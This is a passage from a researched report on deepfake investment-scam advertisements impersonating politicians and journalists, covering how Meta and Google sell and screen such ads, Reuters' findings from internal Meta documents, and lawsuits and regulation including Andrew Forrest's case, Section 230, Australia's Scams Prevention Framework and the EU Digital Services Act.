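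The same format can serve other purposes. Atherton's February review also lists a fake broadcast imitating the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, in which the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the election. Sometimes the same pages carry both fraud and political content. In *Scammers impersonated Navalny team, news outlets to promote fake stories* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined 17 Facebook pages that had run a scam exploiting the name of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Some of the advertisements attacked German political parties. Nine of the pages were still online at publication.

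### Guernsey, Thailand and Greece

For the remaining officials and presenters, Atherton gives a title and a date in his review, but no offer, loss or official response.

Incident 1288, dated 1 August 2025, concerns a deepfake video of Guernsey's chief minister, backed by fake news articles. The same combination appeared in Malta about three months later. Guernsey is a self-governing island in the English Channel with roughly 65,000 inhabitants. Scammers would probably not target so small an audience if a new video and a few articles cost them much.

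The two Thai cases involve presenters from Thai PBS World, the English-language service of Thailand's public broadcaster. In Incident 1254, dated 24 June 2025, the chief executive of the Miss Universe beauty contest and one of the service's anchors appeared in a fraudulent investment video. Incident 1255, dated 28 August, covers a Facebook video that imitated business figures and anchors from the service to solicit investments.

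The pairing works much like the fake interview with Schembri. The presenter makes the item look like news, and the business figure supplies the success story. A newsreader's face is unusual because it also suggests a news broadcast, since viewers associate the person with a studio, a desk and reading out things that other people have checked. The two entries are only two months apart and involve the same newsroom, so they may belong to one campaign, as the two Cypriot entries probably do, but the titles alone are not enough to confirm this.

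In Greece, scammers used a deepfake of the finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, in a Facebook investment scam that the archive dates to 14 November 2025 (Incident 1271). The review also lists deepfakes of one of his predecessors, Yanis Varoufakis, on YouTube and other social media. That entry's title does not mention investments, so more evidence is needed to count it as a fraud case.

None of these four titles mentions a loss. Atherton often puts the sum in the title when he has one, as he did for the Ottawa couple and the Swedish investors, so his sources for Guernsey, Thailand and Greece may not have reported any losses. This is weak evidence, though, because the woman in Incident 1289 lost €53,250 and that title doesn't give the sum either.

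### The Reporters Without Borders count

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, found that deepfakes had targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025 (*Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*, 2026).

RSF sorts the deepfakes into three groups: those that exploit trust in a familiar face to defraud people, those that spread false information, and those that humiliate the journalist. It calls the first group the most common but does not say how many of the 100 journalists belong there.

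The number for investment fraud must be even smaller, unless every scam involved investments. RSF's first group includes advertisements for cosmetics and dietary supplements as well as financial services. It also includes staged scenes, such as the fake arrest of a well-known presenter, that tempt people to click on a fraudulent link.

The OECD's machine-written summary of the same research, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide*, mentions defamation, harassment, threats and disinformation, but not scams. It reports that women were the targets in 74% of cases. That figure covers every use of deepfakes, including pornography, so it may not hold for fake investment advice, where the people known to have been imitated include men such as Mellqvist, Zammit and Bonanno.

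The summary also uses the word "cases" for the 100, whereas RSF counted journalists. The difference is large, because RSF says a single journalist may face hundreds of fake items at once. The total is therefore a minimum number of people and is a very poor guide to the number of videos.

RSF says the cases it found are only the visible part of a much larger problem. Its 100 journalists are not a random sample, so even a full breakdown could not give the true proportion of fraud. One of its best-known examples, a fake recording of the Slovak journalist Monika Tódová discussing how to rig an election, dates from September 2023, before the period the count covers.

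Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* analysed 58 incidents, five of which involved sexual deepfakes. These figures cannot reliably be added to RSF's because the two organisations may have recorded some of the same people.

Deepfake scams are probably easier to miss than other kinds of deepfake. Someone who wants to humiliate a journalist or influence an election needs many people to see the fake, often including the journalist. A scammer needs to reach only people who might pay, and usually buys sponsored posts to reach them. RSF found that journalists seldom get warning. They hear about the videos from relatives, viewers who believed the videos, or angry strangers who have already lost money.

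## How Meta and Google sell, screen and remove the advertisements

The people behind the Roger Cook video bought advertising from Google, which owns YouTube, and those who imitated Swedish investors bought it from Meta. Both companies sell most of their advertising space automatically, so an advertisement for a fake trading platform goes through the same steps as one for a legitimate product.

### From a new account to a stranger's phone

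To advertise on Facebook or Instagram, an advertiser first opens a user account with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta doesn't check these details, it cannot know who its customer is, and anyone it bans can sign up again. The advertiser then uploads a picture or video, chooses the countries where it should appear and sets a budget. Software checks the advertisement against Meta's rules. An advertisement that passes competes in an automated auction for space on each user's screen. The result depends on how much the advertiser will pay and how likely that user seems to respond.

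In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz set out to advertise a made-up cryptocurrency business on Meta. He describes the test in one of the prize-winning stories collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. His advertisements asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. Meta forbids such get-rich-quick offers. Horwitz bought access to accounts from three small agencies, for $30 or less each, after telling them he meant to break the rules.

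Within 20 minutes after a reporter clicked "publish", his advertisements began to change from "In Review" to "Active". They ran for a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people contacted him, and he told them he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

He had planned to spend about $300, so each enquiry cost him roughly $8 at most. The fake platforms in Cyprus and Malta asked for a first payment of around €250, so two deposits would more than cover the campaign.

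Horwitz used no deepfake, however, and he took an unusual route by seeking out accounts that came through Meta's large Chinese agency partners. When Meta's software flags an advertisement from one of these partners, the advertisement stays up until a member of staff has reviewed it. Meta often removes other advertisers' flagged advertisements at once, as Horwitz found in an earlier trial. His test therefore shows how weak the screening was on one route that scammers are known to use, but the screening may have been stricter elsewhere.

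Meta's Advantage+ feature also produced ten variants of Horwitz's advertisements, with AI-generated people of different ethnicities and new text, including a promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The software prompted him to approve them all, so that it could test each one and move his money to those that did best. Horwitz declined. The feature may spare scammers on Meta's platforms most of the work of adjusting their clips, which Atherton supposed they do themselves.

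### Why one click can bring more of the same

An advertising system like this chooses what to show people partly from what they have clicked on before. When someone opens an advertisement for a trading scheme, even if only out of curiosity, the software treats the click as a sign of interest and becomes more likely to show that person another one. Meta's staff noted in internal documents that Horwitz reviewed that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them.

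Two victims' accounts fit this explanation. The woman in Malta saw videos of three more politicians two days after she saw the fake video of Robert Abela. *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025) describes the other victim, a former police officer from Belfast whom it calls Karen. She noticed a Facebook advertisement in which Prime Minister Keir Starmer discussed investment bonds with the broadcaster Piers Morgan. Later that day, she saw a video in which the consumer finance journalist Martin Lewis seemed to recommend the same bonds. Karen thought the two were separate news stories, entered her contact details and lost £2,350, which her bank eventually covered.

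Neither account proves that personalisation was responsible, since a scammer who shows several videos to one broad audience would get the same result. Whatever the cause, repetition matters because a second famous person's apparent endorsement looks like independent confirmation of the first, and because the people who see the most fakes may be those who have already responded to one.

### The documents behind Incident 1268

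Incident 1268 concerns Meta's advertising business as a whole rather than a particular deepfake. It belongs in an archive of AI incidents because automated systems choose the audience and screen the advertisers. Its source is Horwitz's story of 6 November 2025 about a cache of internal Meta documents. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Horwitz that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach, and he answered some of the individual points.

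| Internal documents | Stone's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements. The true figure was lower, but he declined to give it |
| Users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year | No direct answer reported, but user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months |
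| Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud | No direct answer reported |
| Likely scammers below that threshold paid higher prices | The aim was to make them less competitive. Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

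The $16 billion includes advertisements for illegal casinos, sexual services and banned medical products as well as fraud. The 15 billion is the number of times scam advertisements appeared on a screen, and one advertisement can appear many thousands of times. Meta therefore earns about an eighth of a cent per appearance, which is the $7 billion divided by the number of appearances in a year.

In November 2024, Meta staff estimated that scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which matches the estimate of $7 billion a year. These include fake endorsements by public figures, but also advertisements that imitate well-known brands. Nobody has published the share that used deepfakes.

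If the software rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, and the ratings are accurate, about 900 of them are scammers and 100 are honest. The 95% rule allows all 1,000 to keep advertising. A ban would stop the scammers but also cut off the 100 legitimate businesses. Meta could avoid much of that harm by suspending all 1,000 until they proved who they were.

Meta instead charged suspected scammers more, through what it called "penalty bids". A suspected scammer has to offer more than an honest business to win the same auction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer used to pay $10,000 for a million appearances. With the penalty, the scammer wins only 700,000 but pays $13 per thousand instead of $10, for a total of $9,100. Users see 30% fewer of the advertisements, while Meta loses only 9% of the income. Stone described roughly this pattern, which explains why the policy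 appealed to a company that wanted less fraud without a sudden fall in revenue.

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, and some big spenders kept their accounts despite more than 500 strikes. In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. One employee wrote that "current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta had removed the advertisements for other reasons.

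Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. But its total revenue was growing and passed $200 billion in 2025, according to *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), an Associated Press story on the website of the American network ABC News. Since 7.3% of $200 billion is more than $14 billion, meeting the 2025 target would have reduced the income from these sources much less than it reduced their share of revenue. It is unknown whether Meta met the target.

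Other outlets repeated the figures, but the figures come from Reuters's copies of the documents. Fortune (2025), for example, cites Reuters for its estimates. Some details also changed. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), Meta's systems block only advertisements that they rate as 95% certain to be fraudulent, but Horwitz wrote that 95% certainty was the threshold for banning an advertiser. The two rules are different because Meta can remove one advertisement and leave the account open.

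### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

In December 2025, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported that Meta had briefly tried much harder to stop banned advertisements from China. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024 to reach customers abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of that money came from advertisements for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

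Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even so, the figures are good evidence that Meta could halve banned advertising from its most difficult market within months, and that the gains did not last once the extra effort stopped.

Some of these advertisements recruited victims for a pump and dump like those in Sweden. American prosecutors said in March 2025 that the FBI had seized $214 million from the scheme's promoters, who had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups. Stone said Meta had cooperated with the investigation and removed thousands of accounts. Fortune describes a similar approach, in which Instagram advertisements used deepfake videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist associated with Goldman Sachs, to lure people into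 WhatsApp groups.

### What £21,000 bought

In August 2024, the media research firm Fenimore Harper used data from Meta's Ad Library, a searchable public collection of advertisements, to examine fake endorsements by Keir Starmer. *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation* counts 259 of them among the 595 advertisements that mentioned him in the month after Britain's July election. In one, a fake Starmer launched a "National Invest Platform", and in another, a fake Prince William said the royal family supported it. The advertisements led to a supposed trading platform called Immediate Edge, which asked visitors for their name, phone number and email address.

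The scammers spent up to £21,025 and reached up to 891,834 people. That is about £81 per advertisement and 2.4 pence per person.

The figure of 2.4 pence per person is a rough estimate. Meta publishes ranges for spending and reach, and Fenimore Harper used the maximum of both, so the true cost could be higher or lower. The ranges for reach also count impressions, the number of times an advertisement appeared. If some people saw the advertisements more than once, the scammers reached fewer people and paid more for each.

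A campaign at this price needs very few victims to cover its advertising. If the first payment was £200, about 105 people would have to pay it, or one in every 8,500 reached. Victims of online investment scams who contacted the consumer organisation Which? in 2025 had lost an average of £11,865, according to Cavaglieri, and two losses of that size would cover the advertising. One loss of more than £162,000 raises this average considerably, and the scammers also have to pay for websites and callers. Still, a moderate increase in advertising prices seems unlikely to deter them, which is a serious weakness of penalty bids.

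The payment currencies were an obvious warning sign. The advertisements addressed British citizens, but almost three quarters of the money was in Thai baht and US dollars, and only £99 was in sterling. Payment in a foreign currency is a good reason to check an advertiser who claims to be Britain's prime minister, though it doesn't prove fraud or show where the buyer lives.

Fenimore Harper also tested whether software could find the advertisements. It had Meta's own language model, Llama 3.1, score each advertisement that mentioned Starmer for fraud, and found at least 15 near-identical copies still running on 9 August. The firm sells this kind of monitoring and did not report how often the model flagged genuine advertisements. But these copies used the same text, images and links as earlier ones, so they should have been among the easiest to catch.

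Anyone who searched Google to check the offer could also be misled. Scammers had got their own text into the highlighted answer at the top of the results, so a search for "Immediate Edge" showed an endorsement first and the negative reviews several paragraphs further down.

Dark Reading's *UK Royal Family, Prime Minister Deepfakes Make Rounds on Meta* misreports the scammers' advertising costs as the victims' losses. It says the 891,834 people had "collectively spent £21,053 due to the ads", but that is what the scammers paid Meta. The figure appears in Fenimore Harper's summary and differs slightly from the study's detailed total. The study does not estimate losses.

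### Checking faces, identities and licences

In principle, the facial recognition that Meta uses against celebrity impersonation is well suited to catching deepfake advertisements. Scammers can disguise a web address or a company name, but they have to keep the face recognisable for the endorsement to work. However, the software can only match people whose pictures it has, so it may protect a famous actor better than a Guernsey politician or a Swedish financial journalist. A match also doesn't show whether the person agreed to appear.

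In March 2026, Meta announced more AI systems, including some that examine text, images and context together to detect impersonation and others that look for links to imitation websites. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives no detection rate for either kind, so their effect on fake endorsements is unknown.

Advertiser verification checks who is paying for an advertisement. Reuters found that Meta's staff had studied its effects in Taiwan, which made verification compulsory. Before this requirement, unverified advertisers there produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which has similar rules, scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%.

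Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls, of 96% in the rate of investment scam advertisements and 94% in impersonation. Its figures cover narrower categories over a longer period, and Taiwan had also introduced fines, its own scanning software and a website for public reports. The ministry's result is encouraging for the combined measures, but Meta's figure of 29% is a better guide to the effect of verification alone.

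When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, some of the fraud moved to other countries. Advertisers often choose several countries at once, and Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often in the remaining ones. Meta staff noted in March 2025 that this shifted both the revenue and the harm to those countries.

Meta decided against requiring verification everywhere. It estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion and that losing advertisers would reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best with other measures. Meta now plans for verified advertisers to supply 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March and 55% in 2024. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Based on 2025 revenue, the remaining 10% would be about $20 billion, so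 the plan relies heavily on Meta correctly identifying low-risk businesses.

Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's 70% is a share of revenue, which comes disproportionately from large companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. There is some evidence that Google's checks deter scammers. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that Google required thorough identity checks.

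Yet the Roger Cook advertisement ran on YouTube that November. Nobody has reported whether Google had verified the buyer. Verification can fail if scammers hijack or rent a genuine account. Propellerfish also found that some Chinese advertisers used AI to forge documents. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, gave a nonexistent headquarters address.

For financial products, the companies sometimes ask advertisers for a licence as well as proof of identity. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that Google announced verification requirements for financial services advertisers in countries including Ireland and New Zealand, and that Meta expanded verification in Thailand in October 2025. The two Thai deepfakes in Atherton's list predate Meta's expansion.

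In India, Meta (2025) requires anyone advertising investments to show registration with the securities regulator or, if exempt, to verify their identity or business another way. The verified details then appear on the advertisement. Meta began enforcing the rule in July 2025 at the earliest, and later for some advertisers. Horwitz's advertisements ran in India that November, when the system barred him only from Taiwan and Singapore. The rule may not yet have applied to his accounts, or the software may have failed to recognise an offer of 10% a week as an investment. Such a failure would point to a general weakness of licence checks, because scammers can avoid them by describing their product as something else.

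### Removals, and advertisements that return

Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That 92% can include advertisements that many people saw, since a deepfake seen by 3,000 people counts towards it if none of them reported it before Meta removed it. Meta removed the other 8%, almost 13 million advertisements, only after a report.

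The total also leaves out the scam advertisements that Meta missed. For violent content on Facebook, Meta publishes "prevalence", the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This was about 0.15% in early 2026. The same measure for scam advertisements would be far more informative than a count of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives only the removals for these advertisements and says that the company is just beginning to share data on fraud.

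The fall in user reports, which Stone also cited, could mean that people see fewer scams or that they have stopped reporting them. Consumer groups found that reporting often achieves nothing. Meta rejected their reports on nearly 43% of the advertisements they flagged as illegal, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026). BEUC, the European federation of such groups, had asked for action against Meta and is not a neutral source, but its test measures how often Meta rejects reports, which Meta's own totals do not.

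Advertisements that Meta removes tend to come back in a slightly different form, as Trish Blake complained in Western Australia. In early 2024, Fenimore Harper's *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta's Platform* (2024) counted 143 advertisements in a deepfake campaign that may have reached more than 400,000 people. The Starmer campaign that summer was almost twice as large. Six months after that study, Karen saw another fake Starmer on Facebook.

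In July 2025, Cavaglieri of Which? opened Facebook and within minutes found advertisements that led to an imitation BBC story about Martin Lewis. The advertisements stayed up for two days. An earlier scam reported to Which? had used almost the same format, with Piers Morgan in place of Lewis. The advertiser behind the Lewis story had last posted in 2021, which suggests that scammers had taken over a dormant account. Which? wants extra checks on accounts that start advertising after a long silence. This is sensible because the checks would not depend on recognising the deepfake.

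In October, Which? also found eight deepfake cryptocurrency videos on YouTube. YouTube removed all eight after being told about them. Cavaglieri does not make clear whether the videos were paid advertisements or ordinary uploads.

In *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme*, Ramsey later reported five more deepfake videos on Facebook and Instagram, seen by 11,840 accounts. They promoted Quantum AI, which Which? had warned about several times. The Facebook page behind them had 69 positive reviews, of which 64 were posted on one day and all but one had no text. Meta told Ramsey that its systems had already removed some of the posts and that it would investigate the others.

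A consumer journalist with no special access could keep finding such advertisements while Meta was reporting record removals. These searches were small and deliberate, so they cannot show how common the advertisements are.

Searches of Meta's Ad Library may also become less reliable. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had studied which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators and other users searched for there. Staff repeated those searches and deleted the scam ads they found, with the stated aim of making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, the searches returned no scam ads for four days in a row. Meta then used the method in other countries.

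Stone said this was not misleading, because the advertisements also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. They did, and that helped the people who would have seen them. But regulators were using the searches to sample the whole platform, and the results stopped being representative once Meta removed the advertisements those searches would find. A low count in the Ad Library since then is weaker evidence of progress than it would have been before.

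In October 2026, Meta also joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African scam networks. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) calls the operation the largest of its kind. Arrests could have a more lasting effect than removing advertisements one at a time, though nobody has linked this operation to the deepfakes in Atherton's list.

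On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta was not doing enough against scam advertisements. It counted millions of these advertisements in the EU, with billions of impressions. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta had not properly assessed this tactic and had failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk. It wants Meta to find out who its advertisers are and to exchange warnings with banks.

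ABC News reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to its removals, its use of verification and its AI tools against impersonation. BEUC wants the Commission to investigate Google and TikTok too, because its members found financial scams on all three companies' platforms.

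## Whether platforms are liable: Andrew Forrest's lawsuit and newer laws

The Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest has tried for years to make Meta legally responsible for advertisements that use his face. Prosecutors in Australia dropped his criminal case in April 2024, but his civil case in California was still open in late 2026. The civil case could help settle whether a platform shares liability for a scam when its software has reworked the advertisement.

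### The "Quantum AI" video and the older advertisements

On 27 January 2024, the investigation firm Cybertrace reportedly found a Facebook video in which Forrest seemed to endorse "Quantum AI", the supposed trading platform. The video's makers had altered footage of a 2023 talk at the Rhodes Trust, an Oxford scholarship charity, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1260* (2025). Atherton gave the video its own incident number in November 2025 and included it in his February 2026 roundup, about two years after it was found.

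The lawsuit is older than this video and covers far more. Forrest sued in September 2021 over advertisements that began in 2019. Some contained deepfakes, while others used testimonials from invented investors who claimed to have turned $250 into millions within months. Much of his case does not depend on deepfakes.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss*, from June 2024, summarises Forrest's account, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Forrest did not use social media before 2014, when he discovered that impostors were running Facebook pages in his name. Meta urged him to open a verified page and then removed only some of the fakes. In May 2019 a senior Meta executive offered him a "direct line" for reporting scam advertisements. The company's lawyers later wrote that it had adjusted its detection systems,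 but the advertisements continued. An investigation that Forrest paid for found that the advertisers were outside the United States, some of them in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

### The criminal case in Australia

Forrest accused Meta of breaking Australia's anti-money-laundering laws by letting scammers use its software and platform. He relied on a rule that allows an individual to prosecute a foreign company if the attorney general consents, according to Reuters' *Australian prosecutors drop billionaire Forrest's case against Meta* (2024). But a private citizen cannot prosecute the most serious charges, those tried on indictment, so public prosecutors had to take over, according to The New Daily's *Facebook v Twiggy* (2024). They dropped the case on 12 April 2024, citing insufficient evidence without elaborating.

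Their decision does not clear Meta. Forrest had alleged criminal recklessness, which would have required proving beyond reasonable doubt what the company knew about the risk, while a civil claim requires less proof. Meta said it did not want scams on its platforms and would keep working to prevent them. By Forrest's count, more than 1,000 advertisements with his face appeared on Facebook between April and November 2023, four years after the executive offered him the direct line.

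### What Section 230 protects

In California, Meta relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The defence applies only if the company is acting as the provider of an online service, somebody else provided the content, and the claim treats the company as the content's publisher or speaker.

Forrest first argued that the Section 230 defence could not apply because everything he complained of had happened outside the United States. Judge P. Casey Pitts disagreed. Section 230 limits what American courts can hold a company liable for, so it applies to any case they hear, wherever the advertisement ran. A Cypriot politician or Swedish journalist who sued Meta in California would face the same defence.

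Forrest also lost the argument that Meta was not acting as an online service when it sold advertising. He did better on the second part of the defence. A company loses its protection for content it helped to create, even in part, but only if it contributed materially to what makes the content illegal.

If a scammer uploads a fake video of Forrest and Meta's software adds music, the advertisement becomes more attractive but no more false. If the software adds a line promising a guaranteed weekly income, that false promise comes from the software rather than the scammer. A harder case is software that turns a photograph of Forrest into a video. The scammer chose to use his face, but the software produced a new image of it, and Forrest's complaint is about the use of his face.

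He alleges that Meta's tools do several of these things. One tool, on by default, combines the advertiser's pictures, video, text and sound into different versions of an advertisement and can tailor them to each viewer. It can also make videos from still images. Another tool uses generative AI to change an advertisement so that more people respond. Meta called the allegations erroneous.

Pitts let the case continue because Meta had not met its burden of showing that there could be no factual dispute about who made the advertisements. He did not decide whether Meta had helped to make them. He also remarked that Forrest did not clearly explain how the tools worked or what they had added to these advertisements.

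Two claims survived, one for negligence, meaning that Meta ran its advertising business without reasonable care, and one for misappropriation of Forrest's name and likeness. To prove misappropriation, he must show that Meta benefited from using his identity in particular, beyond being paid for the ad space. He argues that a famous face holds users' attention and that Meta earns more when users engage. Pitts dismissed the claims that Meta failed to warn users and should return its profits, but allowed Forrest to rewrite them.

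The November 2025 Reuters test gives his theory some support, because Meta's software wrote a new promise of income for the reporter's fake advertisements. But Meta had no such text generator when the first Forrest advertisements ran in 2019, so his argument is probably stronger for the recent ones.

### The missing records

To connect the tools to the advertisements, Forrest needs to know what users saw and how Meta's systems had changed the scammers' originals. Meta no longer has much of that data. Billionaires.Africa (2026) reported that in April 2026 his lawyers were asking Pitts to punish the company by taking away its Section 230 defence.

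Pitts ruled on 10 August. Meta had a duty to keep the evidence from 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put it on notice, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). The company said it needed two years to learn that the data existed in its own systems. Pitts called this "simply not credible" and found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm, AFP reported.

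Cyber Daily reports that where an advertisement's records are missing, Pitts will tell the jury to assume that Meta's tools helped create it. Meta must also pay Forrest's costs, and may not argue that he could have proved wrongdoing only with its data. This helps Forrest a great deal, but the jury must still decide what the tools added. If they added only music and a brighter background, Section 230 may still protect Meta.

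Pitts did not rule out a Section 230 defence. AFP expected Meta to ask him to dismiss the case on those grounds at a hearing before the end of 2026. No outcome is known. If he refuses, Meta will probably have to go through a trial before it can appeal on this point. In a separate case brought by California and other states, the appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 gives companies a defence but not immunity from being sued, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal of Section 230*.

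### Investors who sued over pump and dumps

Other victims have used Forrest's argument. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same California court, decided two cases about Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a blog post by the internet law professor Eric Goldman, compares the two cases.

In Bouck v. Meta, investors alleged that Meta's AI had generated images and written some of the false text. Seeborg let the case go ahead. He thought their allegations were, if anything, stronger than Forrest's, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In Suddeth v. Meta, people whom the scammers had impersonated complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because Section 230 protects platforms that distribute someone else's fraud with neutral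 tools. On his reading, a platform that chooses who sees a deepfake keeps its protection, but may lose it if it also rewrites the caption.

Meta also argued in Bouck that it did not know the advertisements were fraudulent because only software had reviewed them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman objects that Seeborg hardly considered when a company counts as knowing what its software has scanned. The objection is fair, but accepting Meta's argument in full would reward platforms for never having employees review advertisements.

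In June, Seeborg dismissed the Bouck investors' case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars certain group claims under state law about false statements in share dealings. The Act barred the investors' claims if Meta's statements had helped persuade them to buy shares, and if the statements had made no difference, Meta had not caused their losses. In July, another judge on the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

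Swedish savers who bought small American-listed shares on a fake Mellqvist's advice would probably face this obstacle if they brought a similar group claim in California. Forrest may avoid it because he bought no shares and is suing over the use of his own name and face. Other impersonated people have also had difficulty with such claims. In August, a California judge called Meta's arguments against lawsuits by two impersonated financial professionals "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

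Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam advertisements and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes the whole dispute as one over whether the platform, the bank or the victim absorbs the loss. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media.

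### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Forrest has to prove that an old law on negligence or likeness covers a new kind of advertising. Australia has instead given platforms specific duties about scams. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in 2025, applies to banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms. The digital platforms covered are social media, search engines and instant messaging services, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). Facebook and WhatsApp are clearly covered, and YouTube very probably is too, because people share videos there.

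These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report them to the authorities, and respond to customers who complain. What is reasonable will depend partly on detailed codes for each sector. A platform is not automatically in breach if it misses one fake video of Roger Cook. But if a watchdog reports the video and the platform lets an identical copy run the following week, it would struggle to show that its steps were reasonable.

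A breach can cost up to A$50 million, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Meta estimated internally that it earned US$7 billion a year worldwide from the most suspicious scam advertisements, or about US$19 million a day. The maximum penalty for one breach would equal roughly two days of that income, though a regulator could seek penalties for several breaches.

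Most victims would find a complaint easier than a lawsuit. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* names a free service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, as the single outside body for complaints against all three kinds of company. Having one body matters when a scam starts with an advertisement and ends with a bank transfer, because the platform and the bank could otherwise blame each other. Victims will generally still need to show that a company failed in its duties.

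There may be an exception for small losses. Draft rules published in May 2026 would refund victims without a full investigation if their verified losses were below A$3,000. Someone who became suspicious after paying the A$400 that the fake Cook asked for would qualify, but the victim in Western Australia who lost A$200,000 would not.

Almost none of this was in force in December 2026. The government named the three sectors in the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026), which took effect on 23 May, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Companies had to join the complaints service by 1 September. Most duties start on 31 March 2027 and others by the end of that year. Until they start, a complaint against a platform cannot be based on a scam-prevention duty.

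The detailed codes could come even later. According to the Australian Treasury (2026), the draft rules for banks and platforms would start on 31 March 2027, or the day after the government registers them if that is later. The national auditor, ANAO, found that the Treasury had recorded 15 major delays in its preparations by March 2026.

Under existing law, ASIC has already won a penalty of A$35 million from one bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. No Australian penalty against a platform over the Forrest or Cook advertisements is known.

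### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Cypriot, Swedish, Maltese and Greek videos targeted people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act was already in force when the videos appeared. The Act has applied to the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, since August 2023, and to nearly all others since 17 February 2024.

Under the Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content it stores for others unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. A report counts as knowledge if it makes the illegality obvious without detailed legal study. A platform that ignores such a report can lose its protection, so the reports that Swedish publishers sent to Meta may matter legally as well as practically. But the Act also forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post, so the removal rule does little for the first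 viewers of a new deepfake that nobody has reported.

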